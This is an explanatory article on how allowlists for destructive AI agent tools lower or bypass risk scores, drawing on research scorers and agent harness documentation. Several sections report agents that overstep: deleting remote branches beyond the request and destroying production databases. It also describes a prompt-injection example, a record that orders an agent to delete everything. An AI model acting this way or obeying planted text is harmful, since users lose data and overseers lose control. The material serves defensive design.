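# Allowlists for destructive AI agent tools: how they lower risk scores, and when the lower score misleads

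## Destructive tools, risk scores and allowlists

An allowlist for an AI agent is a set of rules an operator uses to approve certain tools, or certain uses of a tool, before the agent starts work. Operators need these rules because agents now edit files, change databases and shut down services, and mistakes in these actions can do lasting damage. Many systems give each action a risk score, a number or level that determines whether the action runs, waits for a person's approval or is blocked. An allowlist entry lowers that score or exempts the action from scoring.

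### Agents, tool calls and the harness

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it pursue a task over several steps, choosing a tool, reading the result and choosing again. As Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the model receives descriptions of the available tools and emits a tool call, a structured request to run one tool with given arguments. A separate program, the harness, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. One session can include hundreds of these rounds.

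The model therefore never touches the files or the database itself, and the harness is the natural place for a check. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, built a harness that takes each call the model proposes and applies a policy to the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the session before anything runs. The AI company Anthropic similarly explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness permits.

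An online retailer might run a maintenance agent that cleans up its database every night. The agent has a tool called `delete_records(table, filter)`, where `table` names a table and `filter` selects the rows to delete. Data imports leave behind temporary tables that nobody needs by morning, and the operator has approved the agent to clear them without asking. Given a different table name, the same tool would delete the company's customer records.

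### What makes an action destructive

A destructive action deletes, overwrites or stops something, and may be hard or impossible to undo. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) distinguishes the informational failures of chatbots from the operational failures of agents. A user who spots a chatbot's wrong answer can discard it with nothing changed outside the conversation, whereas an agent's failures have effects that remain after the conversation ends. Their severity depends on what the action destroys, how far the damage reaches and whether anyone can reverse it.

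Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, and left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destruction. They analysed the impact of the 207 reports that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Of these, 44% involved overwritten or corrupted files, 39% involved deletion, and the rest involved leaked secrets. In 42% of the reports, the harm went beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the chances of recovery were known, 40% of the reports described a permanent total or partial loss, and 31% described damage that was easy to repair. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they quickly restored, so these shares don't reliably show how often a stray deletion does lasting harm. They do suggest that overwriting deserves as much care as deletion, although it sounds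 milder.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) argue in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. They sort calls into five classes, which the right-hand column below applies to the maintenance agent.

| Class | What recovery takes | A case from the running example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | The agent lists the temporary tables |
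| R1, restorable | A full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change | The agent clears a private temporary table after the harness has saved a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | The agent clears a temporary table that it can rebuild by repeating the import |
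| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | The agent deletes customer rows that only a database administrator can restore |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | The agent deletes customer rows that exist nowhere else |

The verb "delete" applies to four of the five rows, and so does the tool's name. The difference between a scratch table and a production table, the live one the business runs on, lies in the arguments and in facts about the database that don't appear in the call. Those facts can also change from one night to the next. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, a tool created a database table, someone else then added a row to it, and dropping the table as an "undo" erased that row. The database afterwards looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compares only the start and the end would have missed the loss.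 Deleting a temporary table that a colleague has begun to use can erase the colleague's data in the same way.

Assigning tools to these classes is harder than defining the classes. Sufi, working with AI suggestions, rated 148 tools from the pair's own registry and matched the registry's draft label for only 75. In most of the disagreements, Sufi chose a more severe class. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out a recovery and whether outsiders would observe the change. An operator has to settle both questions before calling a deletion harmless.

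Press reports describe agents deleting the wrong target. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a story on a Russian security news site, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 had confused a production environment with a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season of a TV show and months of work with it.

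### How an agent comes to do harm

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic's internal log of incidents includes one in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Similarly, a maintenance agent told to free up disk space could delete the temporary tables and then move on to old sales records because they were larger.

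In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It believes that a resource exists only for testing when other people share it, or that a branch is its own when it isn't. In another log entry that comes close to this, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

Prompt injection is text that somebody plants in what an agent reads to make the agent act for someone other than its user. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* gives the example of a database record that contains an order to delete everything. An agent asked only to summarise the record might obey that order. The maintenance agent runs this risk whenever it reads the contents of the rows it tidies, because customers can type anything into a delivery note.

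The last cause is a misaligned model, which pursues its own goal. Anthropic wrote in the post that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

In the public reports, ordinary error is far more common than attack. Zhong and colleagues found that the model was a cause in 168 of their 290 reports. It took a wrong action in 130 of those and failed to follow the user's instructions in 56, while prompt injection played a part in 21 (a report can count under more than one heading). Injection may well be under-reported, since victims can't report attacks they don't notice. Even so, an operator who treats an allowlist only as a defence against attackers is preparing for the less common problem.

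An allowlist entry matches a tool's name and perhaps its arguments, so it cannot distinguish between these causes. A call to clear a temporary table looks the same whether the agent is doing its job or following a planted instruction.

### Allow, ask and block

A harness can allow a tool call, ask a person about it, or block it. Anthropic's rules and Docker's lists are named allow, ask and deny, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses "allow", "prompt" and "forbidden".

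The products also differ in which rule they apply when two match the same call. Codex applies the most restrictive one. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule. Docker's order is deny, allow, ask, so a matching allow rule overrides an ask rule. Suppose the operator of the maintenance agent allows `delete_records` in general but requires confirmation for the customers table. Under Claude Code's order, a person would be asked to confirm a call on that table before it ran, while under Docker's order it would run without confirmation.

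Allow rules make up an allowlist and block rules a denylist. The two differ mainly in how they treat unlisted actions. A denylist lets them through, so each omission is a gap, whereas an omission from an allowlist leads to a refusal or a question. Destructive actions are hard to list exhaustively. Zhong and colleagues point out that many different commands can have the same effect on files, and that one command can have different effects depending on its arguments. The first problem mainly affects denylists, but the second also affects allowlists, because an operator who approves a command by its wording has not necessarily approved what it does.

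### Where the lists come from

The idea of approving only what a task needs predates AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The principle was mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error. Google Cloud now recommends that each agent have its own identity, with only the roles and permissions its tasks need. For the maintenance agent, this would mean a database account that could not delete customers, even if the harness allowed it.

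Saltzer and Schroeder also anticipated the ask rule. Their glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which lets a person judge whether the access is needed. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as an allowlist entry does, because the authority behind that result may have changed since.

Application allowlisting products are built on this idea. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US standards agency NIST, explains that an application allowlist permits only known good activity, whereas antivirus software permits everything except known bad activity. The guide uses the older terms "whitelist" and "blacklist", and "graylist" for items whose status is still unknown. The software may ask the user about graylisted items. An allowlist entry can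 identify a program by its folder, its file name, its publisher's digital signature or a cryptographic hash, which is a kind of fingerprint of the file's contents. The file name is too general to use alone, since a malicious file can have the same name as a harmless one. The hash is exact, but it stops matching whenever the program is updated.

The operator of an agent faces a similar choice over an entry's scope, meaning the arguments, targets, users and times it covers. Approving `delete_records` by name is like approving a program by its file name. Approving it only for tables whose names begin with a certain prefix is tighter, but relies on everyone naming tables correctly. No scope gives quite the same assurance as a hash, because a hash fixes what a program contains, while the effect of a deletion depends on what is in the table when the deletion runs.

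A larger difference is that least privilege and application allowlisting determine what may run at all, while an agent allowlist often determines what may run without review. Teaching slides from UT Austin separate these questions as "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?". The word "allow" can easily suggest that a rule limits what the agent can touch, when it only determines when the agent must ask.

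The `allowed_tools` setting in Anthropic's kit for building agents lists tools that are approved in advance. Tools missing from the list remain available to the model, although the setting's name suggests otherwise. With few exceptions, calls to a tool listed by name alone also skip the function where developers can add their own permission checks. A developer who wants something closer to the older kind of allowlist has to add a mode that refuses any call that would otherwise prompt a request for approval. In Codex, according to OpenAI's documentation, an "allow" rule also runs the command outside the sandbox, the closed environment that otherwise limits what the command can reach.

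If an administrator leaves a necessary program off an application allowlist, the program fails to start and somebody complains, whereas leaving a harmless tool off an agent's allowlist may mean that a person has to approve a few more calls. An entry on the agent's allowlist that is too broad causes no complaints or extra approvals, and it can remove the only check on a call the agent could already make.

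Allowlist entries differ in how much checking they remove. An exemption lets a matching call skip scoring and review, while a discount means the call is still scored, but lower. If the maintenance agent has an exemption for temporary tables, an overnight deletion goes through whether the filter selects ten rows or ten million. With a discount, a harness that factors in the number of rows could still stop the larger deletion and alert someone.

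## How a destructive tool call gets its risk score

Agent systems score risk at two points. A static score applies to a tool or an agent's configuration and is set before the agent makes any calls. A runtime score applies to one tool call, and the harness computes it from the tool's name, the arguments and often the session history, just before deciding whether to run the call. In the retailer's maintenance agent, `delete_records` would have one static score, while each deletion could get a different runtime score.

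### Scores set before the agent runs

Trustabl's *Policy index* documents a simple static formula. Trustabl checks the code of AI agents against a library of 173 rules, which cover nine common kits and standards for building agents. Each rule has a severity and a confidence, and they determine the score for a match:

risk score = severity weight × confidence × 100

The severity weight is 0.15 for low, 0.40 for medium and 0.70 for high. One high-severity rule flags privileged tools that run without an approval step. Its confidence is 0.70, so a match scores 0.70 × 0.70 × 100 = 49.0. Another high-severity rule flags projects whose default settings bypass approvals altogether. Its confidence is 0.90, so a match scores 63.0. No match can score above 70.

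Multiplying severity by confidence gives a score that helps a developer decide which finding to look at first, but the score doesn't estimate damage. Under the rules for Anthropic's kit, a TypeScript tool scores 7.5 for writing to the file system and 13.5 for having no description. Both findings have low severity, and the scores differ only because confidence is 0.50 for the first and 0.90 for the second.

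The retailer could learn from a static score that `delete_records` has no approval step. But the score would be the same whether the call deleted records from a temporary table or from the customers table, because the scan runs before the call's arguments exist.

### Where the label "destructive" comes from

A harness can classify a call as destructive by checking the tool's name for words that suggest destruction, inspecting the call's arguments, or relying on a declaration from the tool's maker.

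The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, supports such declarations. An MCP server, a program that offers tools, can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. A blog post lists the hints and their default values (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
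| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding to it | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open world of outside people, systems or content | true |

A tool with no hints counts as potentially destructive. The hints first appeared in the March 2025 version of the specification. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the current version, dated 28 July 2026, lists no change to them.

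The specification requires clients, the programs that connect agents to servers, to distrust hints from servers they don't trust. Such a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for developers, warns that clients should "never make tool use decisions" based on hints from untrusted servers.

While the hints were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all hints from untrusted servers. The final specification kept the hints and left each client to decide how much weight to give them.

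The defaults assume the worst when a hint is missing, so filling one in can only make a tool look safer. A harness that honours the defaults can therefore use a hint only to lower the risk score, and it needs to trust the server before doing so. According to the Model Context Protocol post, many servers omit the hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Most clients treat the user's decision to install a server as enough reason to trust it.

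Even an accurate hint describes the tool rather than the call, so the correct `destructiveHint` for `delete_records` is true whichever table the agent chooses. The Model Context Protocol group that works on these hints lists as an open question whether to add hints that can change between calls. For now, a harness has to examine the arguments itself to distinguish between tables.

### A runtime cost, term by term

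The system in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool call's arguments. Its rule-based scorer first assigns a risk level, then converts that level into a cost.

For the level, the scorer compares the tool's name with a list of safe words, such as "read" and "search", and a list of danger words, such as "delete", "send" and "admin". Danger words in the arguments also count, though for less. The scorer then searches the arguments for personal data and secrets, which it rates from 0 to 1, and for external targets, meaning email or web addresses outside the organisation. The levels follow from these checks:

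- **Critical:** the danger count is at least two, or it is at least one and the call also has an external target or a personal-data rating above 0.3.
- **High:** the danger count is at least one, without those additions.
- **Low:** the name contains a safe word, the danger count is zero and the personal-data rating is below 0.1.
- **Medium:** any other call.

The second stage computes the cost:

cost = base × operation × external target × personal data + name penalty

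| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 for low, 2.0 for medium, 6.0 for high, 12.0 for critical |
| Operation | 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending over a network, 2.2 for an irreversible action |
| External target | 1.8 if there is one, otherwise 1 |
| Personal data | 1 + 1.5 × p^1.5, where p is the rating from 0 to 1 |
| Name penalty | 2.0 × r, where r runs from 0 to 1 and reflects high-risk words in the name, such as "payment" |

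A plain read at the low level scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the minimum. An irreversible delete at the high level scores 6.0 × 2.2 = 13.2, which is 33 times as high. With every term at its maximum, a call would score 120.8.

The score depends heavily on whether the scorer treats a deletion as irreversible. If it classed the same call as an ordinary write, perhaps because the harness keeps backups, the score would drop to 6.0 × 1.3 = 7.8. Waghmare and Sufi had difficulty rating their own tools, which suggests that this classification will often be debatable.

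The formula gives odd results for the maintenance agent. It gives 13.2 for emptying either a temporary table or the customers table, because neither table's name contains a danger word or personal data. Now suppose the agent deletes a single customer's row, using a filter that contains the customer's email address. The address counts as an external target, which raises the level to critical and adds a factor of 1.8. The result is 12.0 × 2.2 × 1.8 = 47.5, before the personal-data term raises it further. That is more than three times the result for emptying the whole table. The external-target and personal-data terms make more sense for a tool that sends data, where personal details and an outside address together suggest a leak.

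The risk score also depends on the tool's name. If the retailer renamed `delete_records` to `admin_delete_records`, the second danger word would make each call critical and raise its score from 13.2 to at least 26.4. If the tool were named `tidy_records`, which contains none of the published keywords, the same deletion would be medium risk and score 4.4.

These figures are only the rule-based part of the cost. Pan and colleagues also send the tool's name, a shortened version of the arguments and the features the rules found to a language model, GPT-5 mini. The model returns a risk level, a score from 0 to 1 and a reason, and the system combines that score with the rule-based cost. A language model might well rate a table named "customers" as more important than one named "tmp_import". But its prompt can include the risk level suggested by the rules, so its output isn't always independent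 of them.

The system also accounts for uncertainty about a step's outcome. It generates 200 possible outputs for the step, scores each one, and averages roughly the worst 5%, giving slightly more weight to the worst of these. An ordinary average would barely reflect a rare but very bad outcome. The system then compares the average of the worst outputs with what remains of a risk budget shared by all the steps of the task.

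### Keeping danger and trust apart

In the cost formula above, no term represents how far the operator trusts the agent. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, include one in the score for their security monitor, which rates each call on six dimensions:

- D1 is the danger of the tool.
- D2 is the sensitivity of the target.
- D3 is the danger of the command.
- D4 is the risk built up during the session.
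- D5 is the risk from an agent or workspace that the operator doesn't trust.
- D6 is the evidence of prompt injection.

With the weights from the high-security settings that the researchers used in their tests, the score S is:

B = 0.40 × max(D1, D2, D3) + 0.25 × D4 + 0.15 × D5

S = B × (1 + 0.70 × D6 / 3)

The thresholds are 0.50 for medium risk, 1.20 for high and 1.80 for critical.

Taking the maximum of the three danger terms avoids counting one effect several times. A shell command that deletes a system file involves a dangerous tool, a sensitive target and a dangerous command, but it is still one deletion. However, the maximum can hide important differences. If `delete_records` already has the top rating for tool danger, deleting from the customers table gets the same score as deleting from a temporary table, even if the customers table is much more sensitive.

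The session term rises with the number of recent high-risk events and with unusually frequent calls. By default, ten calls to one tool within five seconds set D4 to 2, which adds 0.50 to B. An agent that deletes a dozen temporary tables within five seconds would therefore get a higher score for the last deletion than for the first, even if the deletions are otherwise alike.

The formula adds trust as a separate term. The table below shows how this affects the score for a deletion with a danger rating of 3 and a session rating of 1. The ratings are illustrative and assume that each dimension runs from 0 to 3.

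| Situation | Calculation | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted workspace (D5 = 2) | 1.20 + 0.25 + 0.30 | 1.75 | High |
| Trusted workspace (D5 = 0) | 1.20 + 0.25 | 1.45 | High |
| Trusted workspace with strong signs of injection (D6 = 3) | 1.45 × 1.70 | 2.47 | Critical |

Trusting the workspace removes 0.30 from the score but doesn't reduce the 1.20 from the danger terms, so the deletion still counts as high risk. If trust halved the whole score instead, 1.45 would fall to 0.73 and the deletion would count as medium. Trust doesn't cancel the injection factor either, because that factor multiplies whatever score remains. The factor matters most when the action is already dangerous, since a small score is still small after a 70% increase.

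The monitor rates some calls without using the formula. It rates a call to a high-danger tool as critical if the target is a credential or a system resource, and it normally rates a plain read of an ordinary project file as low. For other calls, the score helps determine how much further review they get, but fixed rules can override it.

### A learned score

The weights in these formulas are design choices. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, instead learned the weights for their score from examples. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability:

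ρ = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w₀ + w₁φ₁ + … + w₉φ₉

Here ρ is the risk score, each φ is a feature and each w is a learned weight. The score applies to a plan, which is the list of tool calls the agent proposes. Six features are amounts: the number of steps, the numbers of file, database and network steps, the number of different tool categories, and the total estimated cost. The other three record whether any step is irreversible, touches something sensitive or deletes anything.

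Hossain and colleagues trained the model on 300 artificial plans labelled safe or unsafe, and then calibrated it. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the plans that score 0.7 are unsafe. Calibration reduced the average gap between the scores and the actual share of unsafe plans from 8.5 percentage points to 1.3. Unlike a cost of 13.2, the score can therefore be read as the probability that a plan is unsafe, though this may not hold for plans unlike the artificial ones.

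NEXUS detects unsafe plans mainly with fixed rules and a check of the arguments. The learned score helps to choose the response. NEXUS blocks a plan with two critical violations whatever its score. If there is exactly one, it blocks the plan when the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm. If there are no violations, it asks the user to confirm when the score is at least 0.70. A low score can therefore replace a block with a request for confirmation, but it can't let a plan with a critical violation run without the user's approval.

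Adding the score to the rules raised the share of 128 test plans that got the correct response from 36.7% to 64.1%. The improvement came from 35 plans that the rules alone would have referred to the user and that NEXUS correctly blocked. The learned score alone, with a threshold of 0.70, caught only 37.9% of the unsafe plans, compared with 94.2% for the rules. The same nine-feature model also caught 94.2% when retrained as a safe-or-unsafe classifier, which suggests that many of the misses came from the high threshold rather than the choice of features.

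None of the features identifies the table that a deletion affects, so NEXUS can distinguish the customers table from a temporary table only if something has marked the customers table as sensitive. The features also leave out the user's purpose, which mattered when the researchers tested NEXUS on AgentHarm, a benchmark that often pairs harmful and harmless tasks that use the same tools. NEXUS flagged 70.5% of the harmful tasks, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 68% of the harmless ones.

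### How often scorers err

Pan and colleagues tested their system on AgentDojo, a benchmark for how well agents resist prompt injection. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, they report a false positive rate of 36.68% and a false negative rate of 3.93%. By their definitions, and taken at face value, these rates mean that the system wrongly flagged more than a third of harmless cases as risky and missed about one risky case in 25.

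However, the same table gives a false positive rate of 43.26% for an agent with no defence, which flags nothing and so can't raise false alarms. For every system in the table, the false positive rate equals the share of tasks the agent failed to complete, and the false negative rate equals the share of attacks that succeeded, both of which the paper reports separately. The figures therefore describe the agent and its defence together.

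This affects both numbers. The 36.68% false alarm rate includes tasks that GPT-4o would have failed anyway, so the scorer's own rate may be well below that. The scorer on its own may also miss more than 3.93% of risky calls, because it gets credit for attacks that would have failed anyway, and more than half of the attacks failed even without a defence.

The figures are still useful for comparing whole systems. A low miss rate can come from a system that prevents nearly all work. With AgentSentinel, another defence in the same test, only 4.96% of attacks succeeded, but the agent failed 89.81% of its tasks.

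Pan and colleagues also tested the effect of scoring errors by changing 10% of the scores at random. Across four models, the success rate of one type of attack rose only from 45.15% to 45.61%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 63.63% to 59.37%. The system seems to cope with scattered errors because it scores many possible outputs for each step. Scoring many outputs wouldn't help with a consistent error, such as treating all tables as equally valuable, because the same error would affect every output.

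Choosing the right response is harder than spotting danger. Hossain and colleagues wrote another 200 plans without using the vocabulary of their rules, and NEXUS chose the correct one of its four responses for fewer than half of them. GPT-4o, used as a judge, chose correctly for 55.5% but took about 1.2 seconds per plan, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for NEXUS.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) assigns each action the highest of the risk levels from its rules, its analysis of the action and its record of the session. On Yang's own set of 300 scenarios, it made the right decision in 95.0% of cases but assigned the right risk level in only 73.7%, so in at least 21% the decision was right and the level was wrong. Such an error does no harm as long as the decision stands. It becomes dangerous when an allowlist entry lowers the score, because a deletion already rated one level too low may then fall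 below the threshold at which the harness asks for approval.

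## What an allowlist entry does to the score

Suppose the retailer's maintenance agent asks to empty a table named `tmp_import`, and the operator has put deletions from temporary tables on the allowlist. The call scores 13.2 under Pan and colleagues' formula. Depending on the system, the allowlist entry may lower that score, change what the harness does with it, or stop the harness from calculating it.

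### Matching the call to an entry

The harness first checks whether the entry covers the call. According to Docker's *Permissions*, operators of Docker's agent software can write a rule that names a tool and a pattern for its arguments. The rule `delete_records:table=tmp_*` would match any `delete_records` call on a table whose name begins with `tmp_`, but not a call on the customers table. If a rule sets conditions on several arguments, a call must meet all of them.

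Claude Code is less flexible. If `delete_records` comes from an MCP server, an allow rule can name the server or the tool, but not the table. Deny rules can match an argument's value, but Anthropic doesn't let allow rules do this, saying that one acceptable value "wouldn't establish that the call is safe overall". An operator who wants to approve only temporary tables has to write a hook, a small program that inspects each call and can approve it. Mistral's coding agent, Vibe Code, also sets permissions for MCP tools by name. Each tool is set to always, ask or never, according to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*.

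For shell commands and files, the entry usually matches text. Vibe Code checks whether a command begins with an approved prefix. The security proxy grith, which scores an agent's file, shell and network operations, accepts path patterns. According to grith's *Allowlist / denylist*, an entry that is only a file name matches every file with that name. But when a user chooses "allow always" for a file, grith writes an entry for the exact path and limits it to the program that made the request.

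Many systems apply a remembered approval to the whole tool, not just the action the person approved. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, lists three examples: LangChain's interrupt function, ChatGPT Actions, and the default mode of the mcp-guardian plugin. Synwire, a library for building agents, stores an "always allow" decision under the operation's name, according to its *How to*. In such a system, a person who approves emptying `tmp_import` also approves later uses of `delete_records` on other data. AWS advises developers to tie each lasting approval to a specific command, parameter shape or resource.

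Claude Code applies allow rules more strictly than deny rules. If a file path passes through a symbolic link (a name that points to a file stored elsewhere), an allow rule applies only if it matches both the requested path and the real location, whereas a deny rule applies if it matches either one. When an agent joins several shell commands into one line, every command needs approval, but a single forbidden command blocks the whole line. Claude Code therefore tends to ask the user or refuse when a match is doubtful.

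### When the harness reads the entry

Claude Code reads ask rules before allow rules, so an ask rule for all of a server's tools prompts the user even for a tool that an allow rule names. Docker reads allow rules before ask rules.

Docker's software labels each call safe, destructive or unknown, using a list of shell commands and the tools' hints. If no allow, ask or deny rule has already decided the call, the session's safety mode decides it based on the label. The last column below assumes that no deny rule or mandatory check stops the call.

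| Safety mode | Label: safe | Label: destructive or unknown | Any label, with a matching allow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Ask | Ask | Run |
| Balanced | Run | Ask | Run |
| Restricted | Run | Refuse | Run |
| Autonomous | Run | Run | Run |

An accurate hint gives `delete_records` the label "destructive". In restricted mode, which Docker designed for unattended runs, the harness would refuse a call to empty `tmp_import`. Once the operator adds an allow rule, the call runs in every mode regardless of its label, though it is still destructive.

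Vibe Code follows a similar order in its smart-approve mode. It applies the permission rules first, then reuses any approval the user already gave for the same call in that session. If neither settles it, a model judges the call from the user's request and the tool's arguments. Vibe Code runs calls the model judges safe. It holds back risky ones and sends the agent the reason, so the agent can try something safer. It asks the user only if the agent keeps making risky calls or repeats the same one, or if the model can't classify the call. An allowlisted command runs at the first step, so the model never judges it.

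An entry can also turn off checks that have little to do with why it was added. Vibe Code normally requires approval before a tool accesses anything outside the working directory, or reads or edits `.env` files, which often hold passwords and keys. It skips both checks for paths on the tool's allowlist.

### Exemptions

These entries are all exemptions, because a match ends the review before any model or score can affect it. Claude Code's auto mode works in much the same way. According to Anthropic, narrow allow rules for shell commands take effect before the call reaches the reviewing model, while very broad ones are dropped. Operators can change a setting to send all shell commands to that model instead.

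Ascend's *MCP Tool Governance* describes a gateway, a program that sits between agents and MCP servers. The gateway checks each tool against a block list, then an auto-approve list, and calculates a risk score only for tools on neither. All of Ascend's examples of auto-approved tools read, list or check something, and its guidelines put deletion on the block list.

Nio, another system that scores agents' actions, lets the operator choose whether an allowlist match ends the review. In the "exit" mode described in Nio's *Allowlist Gate*, an allowlisted command runs at once. In "continue" mode, the default, Nio records the match as a hint and still runs its scoring stages. Those stages apply the organisation's own policy, which a command on Nio's built-in safe list could otherwise bypass.

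In exit mode, Nio records the final score as 0, according to Nio's *How a final score becomes a verdict*. On the 0 to 1 scale, a call would also get 0 if every stage had examined it and found nothing wrong. A blank would be more accurate, because anyone who later averages the scores in the log will count unexamined calls as the safest ones.

### Subtractions and multipliers

In grith, a match on the allowlist subtracts a fixed 1.0 from a tool call's risk score. grith's *Composite scoring* describes the score as a plain sum over filters that each check for one kind of risk. A call runs if its total is 3.0 or below, waits for a person if it is above 3.0 but no higher than 8.0, and fails above 8.0.

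grith describes an allowlist entry as "a hint, not a bypass". In its example, an agent tries to read a `.env` file that the user has allowlisted. Two filters add 3.0 each and the entry subtracts 1.0, leaving a score of 5.0, so a person still has to review the call.

The effect is small. Subtracting 1.0 changes the outcome only for calls that score above 3.0 and up to 4.0, which then run without a question, and for calls that score above 8.0 and up to 9.0, which go to a person instead of being refused. One of grith's examples in the second range is an attempt to read a private key for logging in to other machines. It scores 9.0 on the first filters alone, and an allowlist entry lowers that to 8.0. An attempt to delete a computer's entire file system scores 10.0 in grith's documentation, so an entry would lower it to 9.0 and grith would still refuse.

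Ascend's gateway lets operators adjust each tool's score, but Ascend advises raising it and recommends an override of 70 to 80 for deletions. The effect of that override is unclear, because Ascend's formula adds it to the rest of the score, while its table of recommendations seems to use it in place of the base score. Deleting from a database has a base score of at least 75 (35 for the database and 40 for the deletion), and Ascend's example override for deleting a row is 70. If the override is added, the total is at least 145, although Ascend's thresholds stop at 100. If it replaces the base score, the total is 70, so an override meant to add caution lowers the score.

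A multiplier takes off a share of the score instead. No published system appears to do this for allowlist entries, though grith once did something similar for trust that it had learned from earlier decisions. In the version documented in May 2026, in grith's *Scoring rules*, the reduction d for a call with score s and trust t was:

d = the smaller of 4.0 and s × 2 × (t − 0.5)

The rule applied only if the same kind of call had been observed at least eight times and trust was at least 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.92, the formula removed 84% of the score, up to the limit of 4.0. Any score above about 4.8 reached that limit, so for the more dangerous calls the formula subtracted a flat 4.0 instead of multiplying the score.

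The August 2026 documentation in grith's *[reputation]* describes a simpler rule. If a call is waiting for human review and its history is good enough, grith lets it run, unless the total score is above 7.0 or any single filter gave it 5.0 or more. The history has no other effect, so it no longer lowers a call's risk score.

### Caps and thresholds

An entry could also cap the risk level of matching calls, for example at medium. No published system appears to offer this. grith does the reverse and sets a minimum score for especially sensitive actions. When an allowlist entry lowers the score for reading a private key, another rule, described in grith's *Meta rules*, sets the result at 8.0, so that a person has to decide.

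Another option is to leave the score unchanged and raise the threshold for asking. The survey cites Cursor, a coding tool, and RTBAS, a research system, as systems that ask only when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold in effect approves every call that scores between the old value and the new one.

PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, has an option that sets the highest risk level to approve automatically. PraisonAI's *Tool approval* recommends the level "high" for production scripts, so that file operations can run while shell commands still need approval. But `delete_file` and the database query tool are also rated high. An operator who raises the level to let an agent write files therefore also approves deletions. Synwire's threshold likewise covers every operation at or below the chosen level.

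grith's *Tuning scoring thresholds* warns about this effect. If an operator raises the threshold to silence a familiar call that scores 6.0, everything between 3.0 and 6.0 runs too, including calls nobody has looked at. A higher threshold that applied only to calls matching one entry would avoid the problem, but no published system appears to have one.

### Exceptions written for a model

When a model reviews the calls, an allowlist entry can be written in ordinary prose. Claude Code's auto mode gives the reviewing model a list of such exceptions along with the rules about what to block. The retailer could write that emptying tables whose names begin with `tmp_` is routine nightly maintenance. Such an exception can override a rule that blocks destructive actions by default, but not the hard rules.

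The user's own request can override the same default blocks, but only if it describes the exact action. In Anthropic's example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" (the project's stored code) doesn't authorise it to overwrite the shared history, but directly asking it to overwrite that history does.

Codex also has a reviewing model, which doesn't examine actions that existing permissions already allow. Organisations can customise the policy it applies. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions automatically, or high-risk ones if the user has given sufficient authorisation. In this description, a high-risk action remains high-risk, and authorisation is a separate reason to let it run.

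A sentence can express conditions that a pattern can't, such as "unless someone else has started using the table". Earlier steps in the session might show the reviewer that a colleague has added rows to `tmp_import`. But the operator can't calculate the result in advance, and two reviewers may read the same sentence differently. Anthropic provides a command that has a model check custom entries for ambiguity. Wang and colleagues' security monitor is more cautious, because its reviewing model can raise a call's risk freely but can lower it only with a separately validated clearance tied to that call and its effect.

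### One deletion under each form

The table below applies each form to two calls that match the entry for temporary tables. The first empties `tmp_import` and scores 13.2. The second deletes rows from `tmp_import` using a filter that contains a customer's email address, and scores at least 47.5. The harness refers any call scoring above 10 to a person. This threshold and the other settings are illustrative.

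| Form | Setting | Emptying the table | Deleting by email address |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | None | 13.2, ask | 47.5, ask |
| Exemption | Matching calls skip scoring | No score, run | No score, run |
| Fixed subtraction | Take off 2.0 | 11.2, ask | 45.5, ask |
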